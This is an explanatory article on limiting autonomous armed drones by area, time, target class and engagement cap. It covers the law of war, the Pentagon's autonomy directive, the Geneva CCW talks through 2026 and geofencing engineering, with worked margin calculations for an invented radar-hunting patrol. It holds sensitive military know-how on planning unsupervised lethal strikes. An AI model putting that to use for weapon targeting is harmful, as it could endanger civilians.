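# Limiting where, when and against what a drone may act on its own

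## What a bounded drone is and why its limits are set before launch

A bounded drone is an armed, uncrewed aircraft that can find and attack targets by itself, but only within limits that people set before it takes off. These limits usually cover where and for how long it may fly and strike, what kinds of object it may attack, and how many times. Armed forces want such aircraft mainly for places where radio links fail. While the link works, an operator can watch through the drone's sensors and correct it. Once the link fails, the operator can no longer do this, so any limits must already be programmed into the drone.

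People disagree about how tight the limits should be. Supporters of hard limits say they keep the drone's behavior foreseeable for the commander who launches it and the lawyers who must approve the weapon. Critics say a drone that cannot exceed its limits also cannot adapt to events its planners did not anticipate. The same limit can have both effects, so much of the argument is about how to balance predictability against adaptability on a particular mission.

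### Selecting and attacking without a human

The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). This includes weapons that an operator watches and could override, as long as they can fire without the operator's input.

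The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organization that promotes the laws of war, uses nearly the same test. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) describes how such a weapon works after a person activates it. Its sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed or a radio signal, and its software compares the measurement with a *target profile*, the sensor pattern used to identify the kind of object the drone may attack. If the two match, the weapon applies force. No person picks out the individual object, so whoever launched the weapon knows roughly what kind of object it will hit, but not which one, where or when. The weapon does not need artificial intelligence to do this, because the software can apply a simple rule about a signal's frequency.

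A drone does not meet the definition of an autonomous weapon merely because it plans its own route, or because it locks on to a truck its operator has chosen and follows it without radio for the last few seconds. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian airfields. The drones could adjust their flight after losing the signal, but operators had selected the final target groups on their screens. By contrast, Russia's V2U, in use since February 2025, can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator where jamming blocks radio control. It is a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target to dive into.

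The American company Anduril makes the Altius series of drones, which can recognize and track targets by themselves. But its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each attack, according to Just Security. The operator can do this only while the communications link to the drone is working.

### What a cut link takes away

A drone is *out of contact* when its operators can neither see what it does nor send it commands. Enemy jamming, which drowns the radio signal in noise, can cause this, as can distance or a ridge between the drone and the antenna. *Views of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2016) listed operation in "communications denied" environments among the military reasons for building more autonomous weapons.

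Supervising a machine requires knowledge of what is going on, enough time to step in and a means of doing so, according to the ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019). A cut link removes the knowledge and the means, so the commander cannot step in even if there is time. The laws of war require a commander to call off an attack on learning that the target is not a military one, but without a link the commander cannot do this. Nor can the commander tell the drone that friendly troops have moved or that a ceasefire has begun. A drone in flight also has no safe equivalent of a factory robot's emergency stop, because an aircraft cannot halt in mid-air.

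*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the ICRC and a Stockholm peace research institute, sorts the available controls into limits on the weapon's use (its targets, duration, area and effects), control over the surroundings (for instance, keeping civilians out) and live supervision. Live supervision is impossible once the drone loses contact with its operators. A commander can choose where to send the drone but can rarely clear civilians from ground the enemy holds. Control therefore depends mostly on limits on the weapon's use, which nobody can add after the link has failed.

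Boulanin and colleagues doubt that limits on where, when and against what a drone may act are enough by themselves, and conclude that human supervision seems necessary in all but the most static and predictable settings. They reached this legal and practical judgement after a workshop with experts, not from an experiment. Still, it means that anyone who wants to launch a drone that will be out of radio contact has to show that the area will be predictable enough for the length of the mission.

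The ICRC also places the decision at activation, on legal grounds. It holds that a commander activating the weapon must judge every strike it might make across the whole area and period in which it is active. Nobody can do that for an open-ended mission. It is feasible only when strict constraints limit the number of possible outcomes.

### An invented patrol

The following mission and its numbers are fictitious. Four fixed-wing drones, which fly like aeroplanes and cannot hover, travel at 40 metres per second. They search an area 20 km long and 10 km wide for four mobile air-defence radars, which are mounted on vehicles and guide missiles against aircraft. The area also contains 400 civilian vehicles. The drones may be out of contact for up to 60 minutes.

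Before launch, the commander knows the size of the area where a drone may act and the longest it is likely to be out of contact, but not where the radars will be when the drone finds them or what vehicles will be driving past.

### The four kinds of bound

A *bound* is a limit that people fix before launch and that the drone may not cross or change by itself. Bounds come in four kinds.

- Area. A *geofence* is a boundary in coordinates and altitude that the drone must stay inside (a keep-in geofence) or outside (keep-out). The *engagement area* is the area in which the drone may use force. It is usually smaller than the area in which the drone may fly, because an aircraft needs room to approach and turn. The patrol's drones might fly over the whole box and have permission to attack in only part of it.
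- Time. The *time limit* is the moment after which the drone's permission to act, or to attack, ends. Permission to attack may well end first, since a drone that can no longer strike anything still has to get home.
- Target class. This is a kind of object the drone may attack, such as an air-defence radar. The class is what the commander means, while the target profile is what the sensors can match, and the two can come apart. A civilian transmitter with a similar signal might fit the profile without belonging to the class.
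- Number of attacks. The *engagement cap* is the largest number of attacks the drone may make without new human approval. Out of contact no approval can arrive, so the cap is simply the total until the link returns.

The cap on attacks limits how often a drone can repeat a mistake, but unlike the other limits, it doesn't make any single attack more likely to be correct. If the software mistakes a common type of vehicle for a radar, a drone with no cap may keep attacking those vehicles until it runs out of weapons, while a cap of one would stop it after the first attack.

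Target class also differs from the other limits in how the drone checks it. The drone can read its position and the time from instruments, though less reliably when someone is jamming them, and it can count its own attacks, but its software has to infer whether the object below is a radar. The limit on target class can therefore fail even when every instrument on board works properly.

A limit written into the mission plan also needs a mechanism to enforce it. One such mechanism is *runtime assurance*, in which a separate on-board monitor overrides the main controller when the aircraft is about to break a limit.

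### Goals, rules of engagement and flying home

Other kinds of instruction, such as goals, are easy to mistake for bounds. A bound only removes options, so the patrol's drones could respect all of theirs by never leaving the ground. A goal tells the drone what to achieve and leaves the method to its software. The ICRC gives the example of a mobile robot that is given a destination and works out its own route, where a more directive program would fix the route as well. The goal "Destroy the four radars" does not prevent a drone from chasing a radar out of the box, and a drone that pursued the goal more capably would be more likely to do so.

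Rules of engagement are orders to people about when they may use force. The ICRC calls them a primary way for armed forces to keep operational control of their weapons. The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) also addresses them to the people who authorize and operate such weapons, and sets design requirements separately. People can interpret a phrase like "hostile intent", but a rule can serve as a bound only after somebody has turned it into coordinates, times, counts or sensor patterns. This works well for "no attacks north of the river" but mostly not for "hostile intent".

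When a drone loses its signal, it follows a lost-link routine, which has it climb to regain the signal, circle, or fly home. A bound, by contrast, applies whether or not the link is working and doesn't prescribe any action. The two can conflict, for example when the shortest way home crosses a keep-out geofence, so planners have to decide in advance which takes priority.

The 2012 version of the US Department of Defense directive required that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed craft, which may attack only what an operator has selected, not start selecting targets themselves after losing communications. The drones in the invented patrol, however, may still select and attack targets while out of contact, so the patrol relies heavily on its bounds.

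### Older weapons with bounds

Weapons that attack on their own within limits are much older than today's drones. A landmine stays where soldiers put it and explodes when enough weight presses on it. Close-in defences on warships fire automatically at incoming missiles whose speed and path fall within set ranges, normally with a crew member watching. Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition, has been able to detect and destroy radar emitters since the early 1990s.

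A survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which the ICRC cites, counted 154 existing systems with autonomy in some aspect of targeting, 49 of which met the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon. Armed forces mostly allow such weapons to operate autonomously only for short periods, in places with few civilians, and for a single defensive task against objects rather than people.

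The comparison is imperfect because most of those weapons do not move around, and almost all have a human supervisor who can intervene. The patrol's drones roam over 20 km of country and may have no supervisor for an hour. The nearest precedent is loitering munitions, which the ICRC identified in 2016 as having more freedom in time and space than most weapons of this kind.

### Two senses of predictability

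The ICRC distinguishes two kinds of predictability that people may mean when they say limits make a drone predictable. *Predictability of process* is knowing how the system works and carries out its task. *Predictability of outcome* is knowing what will result from using the system in a given place and time. Both differ from reliability, which concerns how often the system fails.

A landmine has a very simple mechanism and may go off every time something heavy enough presses on it, but nobody knows who will step on it or when. The harm to civilians led many states to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997. The ICRC also describes this unpredictability in radar-seeking munitions. The user may know exactly which signal will trigger an attack but not which radar will send it, where that radar will be, or whether civilians will be near it.

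The ICRC proposes constraining the task, the environment, the duration and the area, which it says can make the consequences more predictable. Surroundings vary from place to place and change over time, so a weapon that covers less ground for less time meets less variation. Simple surroundings also help. Engineers find it easier to make an aircraft's autopilot predictable than a self-driving car, partly because air is less cluttered than a street.

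The ICRC's argument is sensible, but it rests on a 2018 meeting of technical experts and on experience with civilian robots, not on measurement. The ICRC does not estimate how much more predictable a smaller operating area or a shorter flight would make a drone. It also doubts that autonomous weapons could comply with the laws of war outside the narrowest scenarios and simplest environments, so a drone with these limits may still not be predictable enough.

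Bounds of this sort limit the outcome of a drone's decisions without changing the process that produces them. If a drone recognizes radars with a neural network whose workings nobody can explain, limiting where it flies does not make the network easier to understand. This matters for *legal review*, in which a state checks, before adopting a weapon, that it can be used lawfully, because the ICRC holds that compliance depends on the predictability of both process and outcome.

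Even for the outcome, a bound only rules out some possibilities. If every bound on the invented patrol holds, the commander knows before launch that no drone will attack outside the engagement area, after the time limit or more often than its cap allows. The commander still does not know whether any drone will attack, which radar it will hit, or whether a bus will be alongside at the time.

Tighter bounds also prevent the drones from doing some of what the commander sent them to do. The ICRC accepts that a machine needs to be more adaptable as its surroundings grow more complex, but in 2016 it had listed increased adaptability among the things that could make a weapon less predictable. In the patrol example, a radar might drive a kilometre past the edge of the box and start transmitting again. The drones can detect it, but nobody can give them permission to follow until the link returns.

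## Finding out what the limits must achieve: policy, law and diplomacy

Before anyone draws a geofence for the patrol, someone has to find out what the bounds must achieve. The requirements come from texts with very different legal force. The law of war applies whichever state flies the drones. National policy binds only the armed forces of the state that issued it, and the United States has published the best-known example. States have also spent more than ten years in Geneva discussing rules specifically for autonomous weapons. Their working draft of December 2025 listed all four kinds of bound in one sentence, but the text they agreed in September 2026 is weaker and not legally binding.

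### What the law of war asks of each attack

The law of war places duties on the people who plan and order attacks. Limiting where, when and against what a drone may act is a way to meet those duties when nobody can watch it. The law sets no specific limit on how large the drone's engagement area may be or how long it may search for targets.

*Distinction* is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A radar built to guide missiles is military by nature. A farmer's lorry becomes a military objective by use when it carries ammunition, and may stop being one an hour later.

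*Proportionality* forbids an attack that a commander can expect to cause excessive civilian harm compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The law sets no ratio between the two, so the judgement depends on the target's military value and on who is near it when the warhead goes off. Attacking the same radar can be lawful in an empty field and unlawful outside a crowded school.

*Precautions* are steps to spare civilians. Planners must do everything feasible to verify the target and to choose weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm. Commanders must also call off an attack if the target turns out to be mistaken or the civilian harm would be excessive, but they cannot do this without a link to the drone.

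All of these duties depend on the facts of a particular strike, which averages can hide. Suppose a patrol drone's warhead endangers anyone within 100 metres, and its patrol box contains 400 civilian vehicles in 200 square kilometres, or two per square kilometre. A circle of that radius covers about 0.03 square kilometres, so if the vehicles were spread evenly, roughly one strike in sixteen would have a civilian vehicle inside the circle. A commander might well accept that risk to destroy an air-defence radar. But cars keep to roads, and mobile radars often park beside roads. Next to a road with a car every 50 metres, the same circle contains about four cars, more than sixty times the average for the box.

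So to satisfy the law, the bounds have to narrow the circumstances enough that a judgement the commander makes before launch will still be right for every strike they allow. A small engagement area is not enough by itself. Halving the patrol's box, for example, would achieve little if the busy road ran through the remaining half.

### What the Pentagon requires

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and replaced it in January 2023. The new version added geographic area to the limits a weapon must stay within.

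The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required testing and training to ensure that a weapon would complete its engagements "in a timeframe consistent with commander and operator intentions". A weapon that could not do so had to terminate the engagement or seek more human input before continuing. Time was the only limit in the clause. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires the engagement to fall "within a timeframe and geographic area", and within other relevant environmental and operational constraints, that match what the commander and operator intend. Those other constraints could include an engagement cap or a list of target classes, though the department names neither in that clause.

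The department also replaced "seek" with "obtain" in its 2012 rule for a weapon that cannot stay within its limits. The weapon must now terminate the engagement or obtain operator input before continuing. A drone that radios a question into a jammed channel has sought input without obtaining any. The practical result was probably the same under the 2012 wording, which also required the input to come before the weapon continued, but the newer wording leaves less room for argument. A patrol drone that is out of contact and cannot finish an attack within its limits has to break it off.

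Neither version sets a numerical limit. The standard is what the commander and operator intend, so the clause cannot be applied until they have specified their intentions in minutes and coordinates. A commander who intended a three-day hunt across a whole province could in principle satisfy it. The directive therefore requires some limits but does not require them to be tight. Pressure to tighten them has to come from the law of war, which the department separately requires its personnel to follow, or from the senior officials who approve the weapon.

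Three of those officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and three must approve them again before the forces receive them. The department exempts some categories, such as weapons that defend a base or a crewed vehicle under an operator's supervision. The patrol fits none of the exemptions because it hunts radars with lethal force and without supervision.

A modified version of the weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, target sets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that it falls outside what the officials approved. This limits how far a commander can loosen the bounds. Shrinking the patrol's engagement area should raise no difficulty, but adding missile launchers to the permitted target classes, or sending the drones over a city when the officials had approved open country, might take the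 weapon outside its approval.

In May 2025 the department was still publishing the January 2023 text with no changes marked. Planners need to check for later amendments before relying on its wording. The department amended the 2012 version in 2017, but only to update titles and references.

### What the ICRC would add

The ICRC wants binding international rules that would apply to every state's weapons. Since 2021 it has asked states to limit the types of target an autonomous weapon may attack, the duration, geographical scope and scale of its use, and the situations in which forces use it, for example by restricting it to places without civilians. It has also asked for effective human supervision, so that people can intervene and deactivate the weapon in time. The patrol could meet the limits on target, time, area and scale, but not the request for supervision while its drones were out of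 contact.

By August 2026, the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had backed the draft text under discussion in Geneva and proposed two additions.

One proposed rule would prohibit autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not risk serious violations, because soldiers may be wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces and criminals would acquire the weapons. The prohibition would not cover the patrol, because its target profile describes a radar, although a strike could still kill the radar's crew.

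The other addition would restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. The ICRC illustrates the reason with a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. A weapon permitted to attack the bus may arrive after the soldiers have left. A military radar is much less likely to become a civilian object during the hour the patrol is out of contact.

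Limiting targets to objects that are military by nature seems the most useful of the ICRC's proposals for someone setting bounds, because it leaves the drone one less question to decide on its own. But if an enemy moved its missiles in ordinary lorries, the drones could not attack them, even when attacking a particular lorry would be lawful. The limit also does not address proportionality, since a radar parked beside a bus queue is still military by nature.

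### The Geneva draft of December 2025

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as booby traps and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In 2023 they told a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to formulate elements of an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), Brazil, speaking for 42 countries in September 2025, called the group's draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 countries supported that view.

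The draft was a "rolling text" that the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised after each round. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, included a prohibition on using autonomous weapons if people cannot anticipate and limit their effects in an attack as the law of war requires. It also called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Paragraph 7 of its third section listed measures states should take to ensure that control. Measure A concerned the chain of command, and the others directly concern bounds on the weapons.

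- Measure B: the people responsible for the weapon should be able to anticipate and control its effects adequately. The drafters' means to this end included limits on "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements". These are the four kinds of bound in the patrol.
- Measure C: the weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. A drone that learned that radars gather just past the edge of its box could not move the edge. The word "significantly" makes this looser than a bound, which a drone may not change at all.
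- Measure D: people should be able to deactivate the weapon in time, "and/or" it should be able to destroy, deactivate or neutralize itself. Out of contact, the patrol would have to rely on the mechanism on board. Older rules for some mines use a similar idea.
- Measure E: states should confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and use it only against "military objects", to make civilian harm less likely. That phrase is vaguer than the legal term "military objectives", but the ICRC treats the measure as the restriction to objectives by nature that it wanted.

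Together these would have made a decent specification for the patrol. B sets the limits, C stops the drone from changing them, and D covers a drone that nobody can recall. E partly repeats B, because both restrict the area, but E would make a perimeter itself an expected measure, whereas B offers geographical limits as one way to control the weapon's effects.

The wording was still soft, because states only "should" take the measures and nobody had defined how well they must anticipate the effects for this to be "adequate". Human Rights Watch (2026) complained in January that the December draft had dropped a line from an earlier version requiring a weapon's effects to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to the people responsible for it. The chair's July draft restored a similar requirement, now about the weapon's operation and functioning, which the ICRC called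 essential.

### What the states agreed on 4 September 2026

UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a draft report from 7 July, a revised draft from 3 September and the final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, which the group adopted by consensus on 4 September. During the group's last session, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or strengthen it, but several provisions were removed.

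The ICRC's August paper records that the drafters had removed the restriction to military objectives by nature before the session began, so measure E had already lost at least that half.

On 3 September the chair removed another provision, which would have had states refrain from making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a speech-recognition transcript of that day's meeting, records his reasons. Some delegations refused the word "shall" because it belongs in a treaty, and replacing it with "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. The provision concerned what states may build and stockpile, so removing it would not affect a commander setting limits for one mission.

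The loss of measure C is more serious for anyone setting bounds. Hours before the adoption, Turkey's delegate gave Turkey's understanding of a paragraph 36(d), in terms that suggest it still dealt with mission parameters. The following week, at a meeting to prepare for the convention's Review Conference, France's delegate listed the elements missing from the adopted report. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript, these included limits on a system changing its own mission parameters, as well as provisions on legal reviews of modified systems, the technical characteristics of testing, and how to put accountability into practice. Together, the two delegates' statements suggest that the states dropped measure C on the final day.

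The speeches are less clear about what happened to measures B and D. Panama's delegate regretted the loss of some practical guidance on how to apply human judgement and control, and of ethical considerations, which had been part of measure A. But Italy's delegate said that the report contained concrete measures for human judgement and control, and the chair said much the same. So part of the list survived and part did not, but these remarks don't establish whether B's four limits are still there in full.

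The same group's 2023 report is a fallback for B. It already recommended limits on target types and on the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. On 3 September 2026 the chair said part of the list of measures essentially follows the language of that report. A planner can therefore cite international agreement on limiting targets, time and area, but not a legal duty to do so.

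Austria's delegate said the outcome fell well below the country's expectations, with "important paragraphs deleted" and a few delegations bringing fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) was similarly critical of the content but judged the report a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

The states did agree on a description of the weapons, after years of failing to. Aurel Sari quotes it in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Like the Pentagon's definition, it depends on whether a system can choose and attack targets without an operator stepping in. It covers any combination of weapons and other components that is "capable" of doing this with lethal results.

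A drone limited to a permitted target class still fits this description. Before the adoption, the chair explained in a transcribed United Nations session that people may choose a specific group of targets themselves, such as a particular enemy formation, which differs from giving the system a class and leaving it to pick the objects. The patrol's commander has given the drones a class even if intelligence staff have identified exactly four radars, because the drones cannot tell those four from a fifth of the same type and would attack any object that matched the profile.

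Sari points out a difficulty with the word "capable". In a network, one sensor may find a target, another may confirm it, and a third machine may attack it. These roles change during the battle, so nobody can say in advance which machines make up the weapon. If the patrol's drones took cues from an unarmed surveillance aircraft, that aircraft might count as a component and need legal review too. Sari does not think the drafters clearly intended this.

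### What the Review Conference left open

The Review Conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Jurist reports that major military powers, including the United States and Russia, blocked the mandate under the consensus rule. The states gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. Once the drafting is finished, the group will recommend making it either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, and the states will again have to agree by consensus.

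Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a protocol or were open to negotiating one. Supporters argue that the existing laws of war were not written with automated targeting decisions in mind. Austria's delegate had warned in September that, without shared rules, states would develop many national interpretations and so undermine the law.

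Russia's delegate told the September meeting that international law already applies in full to weapons that use artificial intelligence, and that Russia saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions. Russia accepts that human control is important for complying with the law but wants each state to choose the forms and methods of that control. It also argues that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm from war.

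The United States favored voluntary norms in November. Its delegate had praised the September report, particularly the paragraphs on control and human judgement, and asked for more time to work out how existing rules apply and when states should review modified weapons. The United States also proposed that states exchange information about how they carry out their legal duties.

Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the report creates no new legal obligations. Turkey does not take control to mean constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. It holds that a weapon may act autonomously within mission parameters that a human has authorized, including to navigate and protect itself. This reading would permit the patrol. The December draft supports it to some extent, because measure B refers to limiting the engagements that weapons undertake autonomously, which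 implies that there will be some. Turkey's reading is harder to reconcile with the ICRC's request for supervision and timely intervention.

Much of this argument is about who may decide whether a state's limits are good enough. One air force might consider 200 square kilometres and 60 minutes narrow enough for the patrol, while another might insist on two square kilometres and five minutes, and both could cite the same rules on proportionality. This problem worries Austria. A treaty copied from measure B would not settle it, because measure B contains no figures either. Such a treaty would oblige every state to set limits of each kind and give other states grounds to object when one had set none, which is more than Russia's approach offers. States that oppose binding rules can fairly reply that a commander who launches a drone with no limits is probably breaking existing law.

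### The requirements for a bound

For the patrol's planner, the texts come down to the following list. The last column matters because only some of the requirements are compulsory.

| A bound must | Where this comes from | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Be narrow enough that the commander's judgement before launch is right for every strike it allows | Distinction, proportionality and precautions, as the ICRC reads them | All parties to armed conflicts, though states dispute the details |
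| Express the commander's intentions about time and area in a form that testers can check | 2023 directive of the Department of Defense | US forces |
| Make the drone break off an attack it cannot finish within its limits, if it cannot reach an operator | The same directive | US forces |
| Stay within the missions, environments and target sets that senior officials approved | The same directive | US forces |
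| Cover target types, duration, area and number of engagements | Measure B of the GGE on LAWS draft | Nobody |
| Be impossible for the drone to change | Measure C, which France reported missing from the final text | Nobody |
| Work with an on-board means of ending the mission if nobody can deactivate the drone | Measure D | Nobody |
| Permit only targets that are military by nature | ICRC proposal, removed from the Geneva draft by July 2026 | Nobody |

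A sensible planner would adopt most of the voluntary requirements, because the compulsory ones depend on them. If a drone can redraw its own engagement area, the commander's judgement about the original area no longer covers the strikes the drone may make. The exception is the restriction to targets that are military by nature, which a planner might reasonably decline for a mission against an enemy that relies on civilian vehicles. The planner would then have to show how a drone that is out of contact could detect whether a lorry is still carrying missiles.

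## Drawing the area: geofences and engagement areas

To stay inside the patrol's 20 km by 10 km box, the drones have to turn back at a second line about half a kilometre inside its edge, because a fixed-wing aircraft that starts to turn at the edge finishes the turn outside. The strip between the two lines takes up roughly 15% of the box, and could take up about 40% if the drones lose satellite navigation.

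### Corners, floors and ceilings

Civil regulators already have a standard way to specify a drone's area, and it works equally well for an armed drone. In *Operational volume, ground risk buffer and adjacent area*, Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) asks operators for latitude, longitude and vertical limits. The horizontal boundary can be a circle or a polygon. Circles are simpler to check, but they rarely fit a river, a road or a front line.

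The vertical limits can be heights above the ground or altitudes above sea level, and confusing the two is dangerous. Suppose the ground in the patrol's box rises from 100 m to 500 m above sea level. A floor of 400 m above sea level keeps the drones 300 m above the valley but lets them fly into the hillside. A floor of 300 m above the ground avoids this if the drones carry a terrain map or can measure their height directly.

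A planner would normally draw one keep-in polygon for the patrol and cut keep-out polygons from it, for instance around a village. These fences can be static or moving. *A New Approach to Complex Dynamic Geofencing for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Vagal, Markantonakis and Shepherd, 2021) describes static fences around places such as airports and dynamic ones that software generates during the flight, for example as a sphere around another drone.

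Dynamic fences are an awkward kind of bound, because the drone sets part of its own limits. A planner can address this by fixing the rule before launch and letting it only shrink the permitted area. For example, the rule might keep the patrol's drones at least 300 m apart wherever they are, or remove the northern 2 km of the box after half an hour, when friendly troops are due there.

### Inside or outside, and how far from the edge

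To check whether a drone is inside a polygon, its software can draw a line from the drone in any direction and count the sides the line crosses. The drone is inside if the count is odd and outside if it is even. For example, a line running due east crosses one side of the patrol's box if it starts in the middle of the box, and two if it starts just west of it.

Careless software may count one side too many or too few when a line passes exactly through a corner. Safeguard, a device NASA developed to keep small drones inside their permitted areas, also runs a second test, according to Young, Dill and colleagues in *SAFEGUARD*. This test counts how many times the boundary winds around the drone, and zero means the drone is outside. In an earlier paper on the device, *SAFEGUARD*, Dill, Young and Hayhurst scattered a million random points over one keep-in area and three keep-out areas. The software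 classified all of them correctly, so this part of the problem looks close to solved.

But the test gives the same result for a drone in the middle of the box as for one that is 10 m from the edge and will be outside in a fifth of a second. The time the test takes can also matter. On a cheap quadcopter that Vagal and colleagues built, it took about 0.27 seconds, long enough for one of the patrol's drones to fly 13 m with a tailwind.

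The software therefore also has to calculate the distance to the boundary. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (Molnar, Kannan and colleagues, 2024) uses a signed distance, which is positive on the permitted side of the fence, zero on it and negative beyond it. When the drone must turn also depends on its speed and direction. A drone 600 metres from the eastern edge of the patrol's box and flying east at 50 metres per second has about a second and a half before it must begin to turn back, but if it were flying west it wouldn't have to turn.

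### Three lines around one area

Safeguard surrounds each area with three lines. The operator draws the outermost line of a keep-in area, the *hard boundary*, before the flight, and it never moves. The *terminate boundary* lies inside it, separated by the greatest distance the drone could still travel after the device ends its flight. The *warning boundary* lies further in, at a distance the operator can adjust. Around a keep-out area the order is reversed, so an approaching drone always meets the warning boundary first.

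At the warning boundary, Safeguard signals the autopilot to turn away. If the drone reaches the terminate boundary anyway, Safeguard assumes that the autopilot has failed and ends the flight, for instance by cutting power to the motors or releasing a parachute. (How to make such a device trustworthy is a question about the software and hardware on board.)

The warning and terminate boundaries move as the drone's speed changes. Young and colleagues sent a drone towards a keep-out zone over a road junction at 8 metres per second. It turned away at the warning boundary, then tried again and turned away twice more. The first warning came furthest from the junction because the drone was flying fastest then. In another flight, they simulated an autopilot that ignored the warnings, and Safeguard forced the drone to land before it entered the zone.

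*Safeguard with Autonomous Navigation Demonstration Technical Closeout Report* (Geuther, Glaab and colleagues, 2020) describes tests in which power was cut to two drones in mid-air. The first flight was more informative because it went wrong before the planned test. The drone surged upwards when its operator switched to automatic flight, then began to descend without holding its position and drifted downwind towards the fence. A safety pilot tried to regain control. Safeguard cut the motors, and the drone came down inside the hard boundary.

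The first drone travelled about 6 m further than a simple calculation for a falling object predicted, and the second went about 3 m further. The team attributed the difference to aerodynamic effects, including the wind and propellers that were still spinning. These errors are small, but the margin between the flying area and the fence was only about 27 m at its narrowest. The flying area was 50 m square and took up less than a quarter of the ground inside the fence.

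Safeguard's results are encouraging for slow drones with rotors, which drop almost at once when they lose power. The patrol's drones have wings, so they glide when the engine stops. CAA's *UK Regulations (EU) 2019/945 and 2019/947* (2025) gives an example of a fixed-wing drone with a good glide ratio that loses power at a height of about 150 m and needs a buffer of almost 3 km. A 3 km buffer on every side would leave the patrol 56 of its 200 square kilometres. Locking the control surfaces so that the aircraft cannot glide cuts the buffer in the example to about 150 m.

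What the drone would fall on also matters. Dill and colleagues assume that losing an uncrewed aircraft is not a catastrophe in itself, so keeping it over empty ground makes most failures tolerable. That reasoning doesn't apply well to an armed drone above 400 civilian vehicles. In *Towards a New Paradigm of UAV Safety* (2018), Afman, Ciarletta and colleagues suggest that the right safety measure depends on the ground below. Wings could let a drone glide clear of a crowd, while a kill switch over empty fields could stop it from drifting into a nearby schoolyard. The patrol's planner should probably rely on turning the drone back and keep the kill switch for one that fails to turn.

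### How wide the patrol's margin must be

The CAA's formula for the strip in which a drone turns back adds the position errors, the distance the drone covers before it reacts and, for a fixed-wing aircraft, its turn radius. It has no term for wind. Stevens and Atkins, in *Generating Airspace Geofence Boundary Layers in Wind*, show how to include it.

The worst case for the patrol is a drone flying straight at the edge of the box with the wind behind it. Its speed through the air is 40 metres per second, and a wind of 10 metres per second raises its speed over the ground to 50.

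| Part of the margin | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Position error | Assumed, with satellite navigation working | 30 m |
| Reaction | 2 s × 50 m/s | 100 m |
| Turn | 40² ÷ (9.81 × tan 30°) | 283 m |
| Drift during the turn | 11.1 s × 10 m/s | 111 m |
| Total | | 524 m |

The two seconds of reaction have to cover the position reading, the calculation and the roll into the turn. The drone then banks at 30 degrees and flies a quarter circle until it is heading parallel to the edge. Without wind, the turn would bring it one turn radius, 283 m, closer to the edge. The turn takes 11.1 seconds, during which the wind carries the drone another 111 m.

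This slightly understates the distance. When the drone is heading parallel to the edge, the wind still pushes it outwards, so it has to turn a little further before it stops getting closer. Stevens and Atkins derive a formula that gives 402 m for the turn and drift combined, instead of 394 m. The extra 8 m matters less than the uncertainty about the position error or gust strength.

A 524 m strip along all four sides leaves an area of 18.95 km by 8.95 km, or about 170 square kilometres. The margin takes up about 30 square kilometres, or 15% of the box. Banking at 45 degrees tightens the turn and reduces the margin to about 357 m, which recovers 9 square kilometres if the airframe can withstand the tighter turn. The planner could also use the full margin only on the downwind side. With a steady wind along the length of the box, this reduces the loss from 30 to about 23 square kilometres, but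 the drones would have too little room to turn if the wind changed direction during their hour out of contact.

Ceilings need margins too, because a climbing aircraft takes time to level off. For a two-second reaction time, the CAA's formula gives the patrol's drones a margin of about 106 m.

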